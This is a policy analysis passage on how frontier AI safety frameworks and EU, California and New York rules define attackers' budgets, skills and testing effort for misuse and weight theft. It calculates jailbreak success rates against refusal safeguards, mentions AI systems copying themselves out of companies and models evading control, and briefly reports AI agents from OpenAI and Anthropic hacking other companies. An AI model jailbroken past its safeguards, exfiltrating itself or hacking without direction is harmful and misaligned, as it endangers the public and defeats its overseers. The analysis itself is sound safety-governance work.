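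Level 2+ still falls short of Google's level 3, which may add measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that no employee could reach the weights alone. This matters because a background check can exclude someone with a suspicious past but does little about a trusted employee who later accepts a bribe.

The third step is plausible if the thief and the weapon-maker are the same people, but it doesn't cover a more capable thief who passes the weights on. Suppose ten capable groups each have a 5% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and one thief in four passes them on. The chance that at least one group steals and shares them is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)^10, or about 12% a year. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on the weapon-makers' own hacking ability. Google mentions a leak in the first step of its argument and then considers only the weapon-makers' ability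 to steal the weights.

The danger may be smaller than this suggests. A gang that has stolen a valuable model may prefer to keep it, because publishing it would destroy its resale value and attract the police. Buyers would also need computers powerful enough to run it. And if a jailbreak takes fewer resources than a theft, better protection for the weights won't stop attackers who can get the same help through the ordinary product. Google could make any of these arguments, but each is about how thieves and buyers behave, so none of them follows from the weapon-makers being poor hackers.

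Google also arrives at level 2+ for cyberattack, but for a different reason. It accepts that "well-resourced state actors", whom level 2+ is not designed to stop, might want to steal a model with this capability. But it argues that society could cope with the theft, because defenders could use AI to find and repair weaknesses automatically and people could adapt. Google therefore concludes that stronger security and "the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not justified. For manipulation, it argues that the harm would develop slowly and that social defences could work.

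The cyber argument is partly convincing because defenders can use the same model, and Google's own security staff would have it before any thief did. But Google presents adaptation as a response to theft, and a state that steals the weights has good reason to hide the theft. Defenders also have to install their fixes, which can take a long time in a hospital or a power station, while the thief can start using the model immediately.

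Stronger security slows researchers down when they can't copy or freely inspect a model, and a company may have to rebuild its systems to isolate the weights. Google doesn't estimate these burdens or the damage a theft would do, so a reader can't tell how close the decision was. A theft that would cause $10 billion of damage justifies much more delay than one that would cause $100 million.

Using who benefits from a model to judge who could steal it works better for AI research. A model that automates this research is most useful to someone with enough computing power to train even more capable models, such as a state or a rival developer, and these are also among the most capable thieves. Google therefore recommends level 4 for such a model, despite the harm to innovation. It recommends only level 3 for a model that accelerates research without automating it, partly because it expects the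 acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which a thief would not get with the weights.

All these levels are recommendations to the industry, and Google says they will be of limited use unless every developer follows them. Google can accept a lower level for its own model if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same level. It can also publish the weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. An attacker able to defeat level 2+ might therefore face weaker security.

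### Testing for attackers who try harder

Google concludes that its evaluations must be conservative because outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. One way to be conservative is through its "alert thresholds", which it sets somewhat below its critical capability levels. A model that reaches one gets a closer examination. The stated purpose of these thresholds is to allow for progress before the next assessment, but if they are the main safety margin, they also have to allow for attackers with better tools. Suppose a score of 60% on some set of tasks would indicate danger, better tools would add 15 points, and progress before the next assessment would add another 10. Google should then set the alert at 35%. If its testers thought the tools would add only 5 points, they would set it at 45%. A model that scored 40% would then raise no alert, although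 attackers could get it to 65% before Google tested it again.

Version 3.0 called for suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations" in testing. Version 3.1 improved these instructions by adding inference compute and matching all these aids to the scenarios behind each threshold. This is sensible, since a lone amateur and a funded group will use a model differently. But it also means that the test depends on the phrase "low to medium resourced", which Google does not define. If "low" means $1,000 of computing and "medium" means $100,000, one tester could give the model a hundred times as many attempts as another, and both would be following the framework.

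Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation, separate elicitation sections for cyberattack and manipulation, and threat models for each kind of misuse. To compare Google's effort with an attacker's, a reader needs figures such as the number of attempts at each task, the tokens used and the hours experts spent.

Google makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this research than it does, so it may rely on evidence of its own progress as well as on tests. Its reasoning about effort is sound, because it has thousands of researchers with every reason to get as much as possible out of its models, but nobody seriously trying to build a weapon. The Gemini 4 Argon report applies this approach and finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although some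 parts are becoming automated.

However, another developer might get more from the same model without working any harder. Google expects acceleration to come from models combined with workflows, and a rival with better workflows could speed up its research more than Google can. The lower research threshold also requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development, with a substantial effect on the rate of progress. Google therefore might not find out that a model had crossed this threshold until after the acceleration had begun, when a thief might already have the weights.

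## Meta and other developers: attackers described by skill, cost and time

Meta still compares the cost of an attack with AI to its cost without AI, as Google did until September 2025, but Meta has never put a number on the comparison. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to each one. Meta then tests whether a model would contribute substantially to any of those scenarios. The framework mentions cost, time and resources throughout but gives no sum of money for any attacker.

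Meta's framework includes an outcome only if it is "net new", a test almost identical to OpenAI's. The outcome must be impossible to achieve with existing tools and without general-purpose AI "at that scale / by that threat actor / for that cost". Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a chain of hospitals and locking its records costs $200,000 today. The attack would not be net new for a crime syndicate with $1 million, but it would be for one person with $10,000. As with OpenAI's test, outsiders need a cost figure to apply it, and Meta publishes none.

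Meta also uses three different baselines. The "net new" test excludes all general-purpose AI from the baseline. The cyber scenarios compare an attack with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and Meta defines frontier AI as models it is developing itself, so a rival's model may be part of the baseline. Meta defines an uplift study as one whose comparison group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The same model could look very helpful by the "net new" standard and barely helpful in an uplift study, which allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

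### Six scenarios and their attackers

Among its main misuse scenarios, Meta specifies an attacker only in the chemical and biological ones, which give no cost or deadline. The cyber scenarios refer to savings in cost or time.

| What the attacker achieves | Attacker | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| A damaging break-in at an organisation with security typical of its kind | Not stated | "Significantly less cost and/or time" than without frontier AI |
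| Exploiting unknown flaws in popular software | Not stated | The same saving, for flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find |
| Fraud on a very large scale | Not stated | The same saving |
| Known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Not stated |
| Weapons as harmful as the worst known agents | A well-resourced, highly skilled group | Not stated |
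| A new biological agent with significant new capabilities | A group with extensive resources | "Meaningfully" faster development |

"Significantly less" could mean a third less or a tenth of the price. An outsider could at least check Google's old tenfold test, though it had its own faults. Meta's "and/or" also broadens its scenarios, because a model that makes an attack faster but more expensive still qualifies.

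Meta's biological scenarios cover a wider range of attackers than those of most competitors. They include programmes with large budgets, which Google's threshold leaves out, and Meta says it has considered both state and non-state actors. But Meta doesn't define "well-resourced" or "extensive". Anthropic's footnote gives "millions of dollars" as an example for a similar team, which is vague but rules out a group with $50,000. "Small cells" is slightly more specific, since it suggests more than one person.

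Version 2 also lowered how much a model must help. Under the 2025 version, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor. Now it is usually enough to "substantially contribute", or be a material factor. This matters most for rich attackers. A group that could have hired experts doesn't need the model, so the model would not uniquely enable its attack, but it might save the group a year. Models can therefore reach Meta's high-risk level more easily, but the consequences are milder. Under the 2025 version, Meta was not to release a high-risk model and had to stop developing a critical one. Under version 2, it can proceed in both cases if its safeguards are good enough.

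### How Meta rules out cyber danger

Meta first tests a model on simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences. If the model's pass@10, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that the model is not high risk in cybersecurity and need not be tested on realistic attacks. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it as planned until the harder tests are complete. Applying the threshold to each category separately is sensible, because a model that is excellent at breaking codes but poor at everything else could have an average below 75%.

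Ten attempts is few, however. A model with a 12% chance of solving any given challenge on each independent attempt has a pass@10 of about 72% (1 − 0.88^10). Meta would rule it out, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost always succeed. A model that always solves 72% of the challenges and never solves the rest has the same pass@10, but 90 more attempts would add nothing. Meta's rule treats the two models alike, although the first is much more useful to a patient attacker. This mistake may not matter much at this stage, since a model that needs dozens of attempts at simple puzzles will probably struggle against a defended company. Meta could still distinguish the two models by publishing the success rate at one, ten and a hundred attempts.

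For the harder tests, Meta gives examples of what would make a model high risk. One is completing an attack on a realistic corporate network within ten attempts, without setting off any standard alarm. Another is producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

The result in the network example depends heavily on how many networks Meta tries, which the framework does not specify. If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt on every network, ten attempts on each of five networks would produce no success about 36% of the time (0.98^50). With 20 networks, the chance of no success falls to under 2% (0.98^200). So the same model could pass a small test and fail a large one. Meta also describes its standard as "reliable and consistent success", which is hard to reconcile with one success in ten attempts on one network. The single-success reading is more cautious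 and easier to check.

The requirement to avoid alarms makes the test more realistic, but the testers can reset their network after each failure, which no attacker can do at a real company. Ten attempts are therefore closer to a gang attacking ten similar companies and needing only one of them to pay.

Neither example includes a saving in cost or time, and the software example also omits the month of expert work. A model that exploited a critical flaw would count as high risk even if experts could have found the flaw in an afternoon. This makes the test stricter than the scenario and much easier to run, because nobody has to estimate how long a human team would have needed. But the test doesn't distinguish a model that finds the flaw for $100 from one that needs $100,000.

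### How much computing and what kind of access

Meta commits to giving its test agents a "generous token budget", which runs either to the model's context length (the most text it can handle at once) or until more tokens stop improving the results. Testing until performance plateaus is a good way to avoid guessing the attacker's budget, because buying more tokens beyond that point wouldn't help even a rich attacker.

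The "or" weakens this rule, because a model may fill its context while it is still making progress. An attacker could continue past that point by using scaffolding that saves notes and starts the model afresh. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, filling a million-token context once costs $10, so even an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for 100 attempts. A plateau also applies only to the scaffolding that testers used, and better tools may raise it. Meta promises only to consider the tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" when it prepares its test version.

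The framework is more specific about access. For a model offered only as a service, Meta assumes attackers can send it requests and will use the best available prompting and jailbreaks. If customers can fine-tune the model or Meta releases the weights, Meta also assumes attackers can train it further. In those cases, Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get from it.

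This approach is sound because Meta decides how to release a model and so knows what access most attackers will have. But access doesn't determine how much they spend. OpenAI's researchers assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million when they retrained gpt-oss, while Meta's rule would allow a run costing $5,000 or $5 million. A thief could also obtain the weights of a model that Meta offers only as a service. Meta includes stolen weights among the scenarios for its critical level in chemistry and biology, but it doesn't specify which thieves its security should stop. For critical models, it promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

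Meta leaves itself discretion over most other resources. It "may take into account monetary costs" and an attacker's ability to get computing power, restricted materials or laboratory facilities. A test that ignored these barriers would exaggerate the danger, but they will usually be reasons to rate a model as less dangerous, and the framework has no figure that would limit their use. A reviewer could call a scenario unlikely because it needs a $300,000 laboratory, without first asking whether the attacker in that scenario has $300,000.

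Meta makes an unusually explicit assumption about strong attackers in a section on risks it doesn't yet test for. It is considering how to test whether a model could direct drones or other machines to hurt people. It says it could use publicly available scaffolding for this, on the assumption that anyone with highly effective private scaffolding probably has the resources to build specialised models and run such operations manually. That may be true of a state's armed forces, but it is doubtful for a small team of good programmers, who could write better scaffolding in a few months yet could not afford to train a capable model.

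Repetition also matters for safeguards. Meta gives an illustrative standard for BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse questions that could help with biological weapons. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in normal use, and 40% of the time "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set. If this means that the model must withstand every attack in the set on 40% of questions, an attacker who tries them all gets through on at most 60%. If the model has to reach 40% against each attack separately, an attacker who tries three jailbreaks that work independently could get through 94% of the time (1 − 0.4^3), with very little time or money. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

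Meta's reports on individual models may be more informative than the framework. They are supposed to include details of elicitation, the "time and resources spent" on testing and evaluators' access. Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model when it announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). If these reports give the testers' spending in full, outsiders can at least compare it with what they think an attacker would spend.

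### Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and Shanghai

Other developers rely more on labels for an attacker's skill. The wording below comes from Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's newer document. The last row draws on AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. It also draws on *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which the laboratory applied that framework to 18 models.

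| Developer | Weapons attacker | Cyber attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor" |
| Microsoft | An expert, a medium-skilled actor or a low-skilled actor, depending on the level of risk | Mostly low-skilled or low-to-medium-skilled. At the critical level, also a "well-resourced and expert actor" |
| xAI | "Malicious actors" | "Less sophisticated actors" and "well-resourced ones" |
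| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | External malicious actors | People who automate attacks, highly skilled attackers, and well-resourced organisations such as state-sponsored groups |

Amazon's example of a moderately skilled actor is an individual with an "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive cyber operations. A model reaches the threshold if it enables such a person to discover new, high-value flaws and to automate their development and exploitation. The model is compared with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, so the threshold becomes harder to reach as public tools improve. Amazon doesn't define its non-expert in weapons, who could be a school leaver or a chemist with no training in virology. The model must enable that person to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, which is a demanding condition. A model that gave a thousand people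 a 5% chance each would be extremely dangerous without being reliable for any of them. Amazon doesn't specify how much money, working time, computing power or equipment either attacker has, or what grade of thief its security should stop.

Microsoft defines an expert as someone with a PhD in a related field and gives a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) as an example of medium skill, but doesn't define low skill. Its risk levels combine the attacker's skill with the novelty of the weapon. Meaningful help to an expert with a new weapon is high risk, and so is meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known one. This is better than testing a single type of attacker, because a model can help some groups much more than others. However, "some assistance" to an expert with a known weapon is only medium risk, so Microsoft can release the model without further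 review, and no level describes a large amount of help to the same expert. Microsoft tells testers to extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those of the actors in its threat models, much as OpenAI and earlier versions of Anthropic's policy do. The framework doesn't specify those resources, so outsiders can't check the extrapolation. Microsoft is clearer about theft, since security for a high-risk model should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, roughly RAND's OC3.

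xAI states that current models can already give meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running attacks. It expects them to lower barriers for "less sophisticated actors" and to speed up the work of well-resourced ones, including state-level adversaries. It defines neither group and publishes no numerical threshold, although it refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins. The December 2025 version of the framework was more exact about its safeguards: before release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure did not describe an attacker, but it gave outsiders something to check. On theft, the two versions differ in the other direction. In 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient against a "motivated non-state actor". It now promises a documented security goal that covers sophisticated non-state actors, insiders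 and state-sponsored groups. The new list is broader, but the framework doesn't specify how capable each kind of thief is or how much protection xAI expects to achieve.

The Shanghai framework separates the threat source from the model's capability and the environment in which someone uses it. For misuse, the source is "external malicious actors". For other dangers, it may be the model's own tendency to undermine control, human error, or a mismatch between technology and institutions. Most of the attacker's resources appear under "environment". For cyberattacks, the Shanghai AI Laboratory lists a network of more than 50 hijacked computers and a state's private stock of unknown software flaws. Separating the person from the equipment is useful because testers can change one and keep the other fixed, but the laboratory sets no budget or deadline for either. One of its two kinds of cyber test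 assumes a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor" who uses the model against known flaws. A low score on that test is weak evidence about the risk from a state-sponsored group that has unknown flaws to use.

### Expert time, skill or money

Testers can easily design an experiment around a skill label. They can recruit 50 people with science degrees and check their certificates, whereas they would struggle to recruit 50 people with "extensive resources". But they still have to choose how long the participants work, with what tools and with how much computing power. Two laboratories could both use Microsoft's definition of medium skill and reach opposite conclusions because one gave its participants two days and the other gave them three months. A degree is also only a rough guide to ability, because some excellent hackers have none and some science graduates have hardly worked in a laboratory.

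Expert time, such as Meta's month, measures how hard a task is. Testers can measure it by timing experts, but this is expensive for long tasks. Having three teams of three experts each spend a month on each of ten pieces of software would take 90 person-months, or $1.8 million at an assumed $20,000 per person-month. If a team found nothing, testers would learn only that it needed more than a month. Testers could instead ask people who have already found flaws how long the search took, but their answers might leave out months spent on software where they found nothing.

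Meta also doesn't give the size of the expert team. At the same assumed rate, a month's work costs $40,000 for two people and $200,000 for ten. However, expert time is a more stable measure than money, as long as the experts work without AI. The price of computing may halve in a year, but a task that takes unaided experts a month today will still take them about a month.

The main weakness of expert time as a measure is that it doesn't show who can afford to use the model. Suppose a model finds a flaw that would have taken a three-person team a month and $60,000 to find. Almost anyone could pay for the computing if it cost $50, but only a well-funded group could if it cost $500,000. Both cases could fit Meta's scenario, because saving time is enough even if the cost rises.

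Money is the easiest of the three to measure when the attacker mainly needs computing power. Testers can stop each run at $10,000 of tokens and report what the model has achieved, and others can repeat the test. Testers also need to state the date and price per token so that readers can adjust the figure when prices change. Money is a less useful measure in biology, because someone who already works in a suitable laboratory can do far more with $10,000 than someone who has to rent one and learn the techniques. A biology threshold would be easier to test if it specified education, working hours and equipment, with a budget for whatever the attacker still had to buy.

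A developer could define a cybersecurity threshold using both expert time and money. For example, a model would cross the threshold if it could use less than $10,000 of computing to find and exploit a flaw that three unaided experts would need a month to find. The expert time would set the difficulty of the task, and the budget would determine how many attackers could afford it. Meta's scenario already includes the month, so Meta would only need to add a team size and a budget.

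## What law and industry guidance require developers to state

No law requires developers to state how much money, time or computing power they expect someone misusing their models to have. The European Union's Code of Practice gives such figures for people who try to steal a model, but lets developers decide what to assume about people who misuse one. The two main American state laws give no figures for either group.

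### How the European Code treats misuse

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. Its part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to write a safety framework, test their models and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules.

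| Provision | Key words | Figures it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2, elicitation | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | None |
| Appendix 3.4, testers' resources | "adequate compute budgets" | At least 20 business days for most tests |
| Measure 4.1, capability tiers | "measurable" | None |
| Measure 6.1, security goal | "specifies the threat actors" | Ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million |
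| Measure 7.3, report to the AI Office | "how the model was elicited" | At least five random samples from each relevant test |

Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use techniques that are at least state of the art and that match those of the relevant misuse actors. Its examples include adjusting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning the model. A developer therefore can't justify crude testing by assuming that its attackers are amateurs. But specifying a technique doesn't specify how much to spend on it, since taking the best of 10,000 answers is the same technique as taking the best of ten but costs a thousand times as much.

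The relevant misuse actors are those in the developer's own risk scenarios. The Code requires these scenarios to be "appropriate" but lets the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. A vague scenario therefore leaves the number of attempts unspecified, as Google's framework does.

The AI Office could use other provisions of the Code to press for more detail. Capability tiers must be measurable, and a tier that refers to "low to medium resourced actors", as Google's does, is hard to measure until someone defines those words. Developers must also add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation of a model's capabilities. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, and a developer would struggle to justify one without estimating how much harder an attacker might try. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, which surely include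 the choice of attacker, and show them to the Office on request.

The Code describes testers more precisely than the attackers they imitate. It gives a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work as examples of suitable qualifications, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Twenty business days is about a twelfth of the working time in a year, which is how long Anthropic's older policy assumed an attacker would have.

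The report to the AI Office must describe how testers elicited the model's abilities and what access and other resources they had. It must also explain the developer's assumptions about how people would use the model. An official could use this to estimate roughly how strong an attacker the tests represented. The public may learn much less, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards from these summaries.

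Developers must update the report if new tools, further training or more inference compute materially change what a model can do. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. This deals well with attackers who improve after a release, because a developer can't rely indefinitely on a January test that used simple scaffolding if much better scaffolding appears in May.

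### A thief with a million euros

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The European Commission's glossary defines non-state external threats as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This definition matches RAND's description of a crime syndicate (OC3), except that RAND gives the budget in dollars.

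The glossary also defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so a signatory can't leave this thief out of its goal. It must add other attackers it expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. For a model that could automate AI research, these would presumably include states, but the Code doesn't name states or specify a budget for them.

The Code also specifies no assumed budget for insiders, though it defines them broadly to include senior managers, senior researchers, infiltrators and AI systems that copy themselves out of the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, in version 2.2 of its policy, excluded employees with access to the systems that process the weights from the threats it covered. A security goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the Code.

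Google's level 2+ fits the Code better than its earlier recommendation of SL2, because many of the measures level 2+ adds have close equivalents in the Code's list. Google may have raised the level partly to fit the Code, which would explain why it left its argument for SL2 unchanged.

Models that are less capable than at least one freely downloadable model are exempt from the security rules. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing them. One company can therefore exempt many weaker models by publishing a powerful one.

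### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) was stricter. It required security that met "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" against theft by well-resourced and motivated non-state adversaries, including insiders. It also committed signatories to achieving higher goals such as SL4 or SL5.

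The final text of the Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance with which a developer can compare its security. This change is smaller than it looks, because the glossary keeps RAND's description of the attacker. The Code now contains the figures itself, so readers don't have to look them up in RAND's report.

The final Code is weaker than the draft on how reliably security must work. At RAND's SL3, a system can likely thwart an OC3 operation, but the Code requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" by criteria that the developer writes. Two companies could therefore name the same threat actor and accept different chances of a successful theft, such as 5% and 30% a year. The draft also expressly protected training data, code and "algorithmic insights", the kind of know-how RAND covered in 2026, while the final list of measures focuses on the model weights.

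### Enforcement in late 2026

The binding duties are in the AI Act, so breaking the Code is not in itself grounds for a fine. A company may comply with the Act without following the Code, and signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing in July 2025, while Meta refused. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code is also likely to affect companies that haven't signed it, because the Commission uses it when assessing their alternative ways of complying.

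The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity and safety, among other subjects (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October the Office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).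 That inquiry may clarify the Office's powers, but it is unlikely to settle how strong an attacker developers must assume, because it concerns what AI agents did without an attacker directing them.

The Office also has limited staff to question those assumptions. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

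### Expert-level help in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

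- The model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. The same advice might be useless to a student without a laboratory, decisive for a chemist with $100,000 and already known to a specialist in a state programme. The law doesn't specify which of these people a developer should consider. The requirement of a foreseeable contribution to mass harm rules out attackers who could never carry out the plan, but it leaves a very wide range of attackers.

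The cyber part of the legal definition excludes many well-funded attackers. If a gang with $1 million directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack seems to fall outside this part because a human is overseeing the model. Amazon's cyber threshold could cover such a case because it concerns help to a person. Developers who want to manage this danger have to go beyond the legal definition, as several already do.

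California's law is more helpful on the baseline. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous advice simply because a rival's chatbot already gives it, which prevents some "risk creep".

The law requires frameworks to describe how a developer sets its capability thresholds and protects unreleased model weights from internal and external parties. It doesn't rank those parties or require developers to state an assumed budget for any threat actor. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. If a developer promises to test against an attacker with $50,000 and spends only $20,000, it has plainly broken its promise, but the same test would probably satisfy a promise of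 "appropriate" testing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed in December 2025 brought it close to California's law, including the thresholds for deaths and damage and the reference to expert-level assistance. Like California's law, it does not specify who receives the assistance or what resources they have. Unlike California's law, the bill that the legislature had passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they tested whether more computing power, modifications or other software could make a model more dangerous. The bill set no amounts, but developers would at least have had to address several of the resources an attacker can buy.

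California's law requires little detail about attackers. For example, OpenAI's 2026 framework, written partly to comply with the law, adopts its figures for deaths and damage but describes cyberattackers only as "small organizations".

### What the industry advises its own members

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives more direct advice than either state law. It advises developers to state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, and to distinguish between attackers, from novices to "advanced persistent threat groups", the usual name for skilled hacking teams that often work for governments. It also says detailed scenarios should specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

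A developer that followed this advice and published the result would fill most of the gaps in its cyber thresholds. But the Forum doesn't require its members to follow the advice, and the advice includes no figures, so a developer could write "moderate resources" in a scenario and still comply.

The Forum says its members' frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use a model, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its critical threshold mentions a "well-resourced and expert actor". The Forum also leaves open how to compare a small improvement for thousands of novices with a large one for a single capable group, which would require some estimate of how many attackers there are and what each can spend.

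The Forum's collection of members' cyber thresholds was accurate as of January 2026 and included Anthropic's entry on cyber operations. Anthropic removed that entry in February, the month the Forum published its report. Advice based on companies' current practices can go out of date as soon as one of them changes its policy.

Although the thresholds are worded similarly, the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief of May 2025 found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled attackers. Several companies also considered experts in small groups or state programmes. In the brief, a model crosses the critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. To measure that reduction, testers have to know how much of each those attackers need without the model.

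The Forum reprinted six companies' biological thresholds. Only Anthropic's mentioned the attacker's time and funding, and Anthropic has since removed both, so the published thresholds are now less specific on this point than when the Forum began trying to establish a consensus.

The brief also does not settle what counts as "significant" uplift or which baseline to use. It warns that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory, so crossing the threshold should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards. That is sensible, but the assessment then needs to cover the money and equipment that the threshold leaves out.

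### What developers disclosed about their tests

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information from three of them and recorded "Not Mentioned" for the other five: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

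| Developer and model | Attempts or time disclosed | Other elicitation disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on long virology tasks, flexible token limits in cyber tests | Tools, scaffolding, revised prompts, versions without refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts on hacking challenges and simulated networks | Tools, scaffolding, prompting, versions without refusals |
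| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, timed runs in AI research tests | Tools, scaffolding, varied prompts |

An empty entry means only that the comparison found no public description of elicitation, and the company may still have done some. The Code was also not yet enforceable, and Meta had refused to sign it. Even so, outsiders had no basis for judging how strong an attacker these five companies' tests represented.

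The numbers of attempts for the other three are useful. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt at a hacking challenge would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, and at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. Both ten and 50 fall within the range that Google disclosed, so a reader has to know how many attempts each test allowed.

Two set-ups in Google's AI research tests each used about 32 hours in total but divided them differently. One used 43 runs of 45 minutes, which gives the model more chances, and the other used 16 runs of two hours, which gives it longer on each. An attacker could make the same choice, and a budget stated only in hours would not distinguish the two.

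OpenAI's documentation did not specify which of its tests used special training, scaffolding or particular prompts. The Future of Life Institute's comparison contains no figure linking any developer's attempts to an attacker's resources. For example, readers can see that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts, but not why an attacker would stop at 12.

### Fixed attackers or a free choice

A developer that decides which attacker to plan for has a conflict of interest, because assuming a weaker attacker usually makes cheaper protections look sufficient. Letting each developer decide also makes results hard to compare. GovAI found that the European rules give companies "considerable discretion", and that biological tests differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift.

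Legislators could remove the conflict by setting attacker tiers themselves, as nuclear regulators do. The Code already does this for thieves, and a similar definition for misuse would take only a few lines. It might describe two attackers, one a science graduate working alone with six months, €20,000 and no laboratory, and the other a team of five specialists with two years, €2 million and a laboratory. Every developer would then have to report results for both. At least two tiers would be needed because uplift doesn't always increase with expertise.

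But fixed numbers can go out of date quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might instead cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. A fixed computing budget for an attacker could also become outdated. If the price of a given result halved every six months, €20,000 would buy 16 times as much after two years. The drafters recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, which might be too slow for a computing budget but would be adequate for team size and working time.

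A single attacker profile set by law would also suit some models badly. A company that publishes its weights should expect attackers to retrain the model, while one that offers a closely monitored service may reasonably worry more about jailbreaks. If the law fixed only one budget, developers might test up to that amount and ignore what an attacker could do with slightly more.

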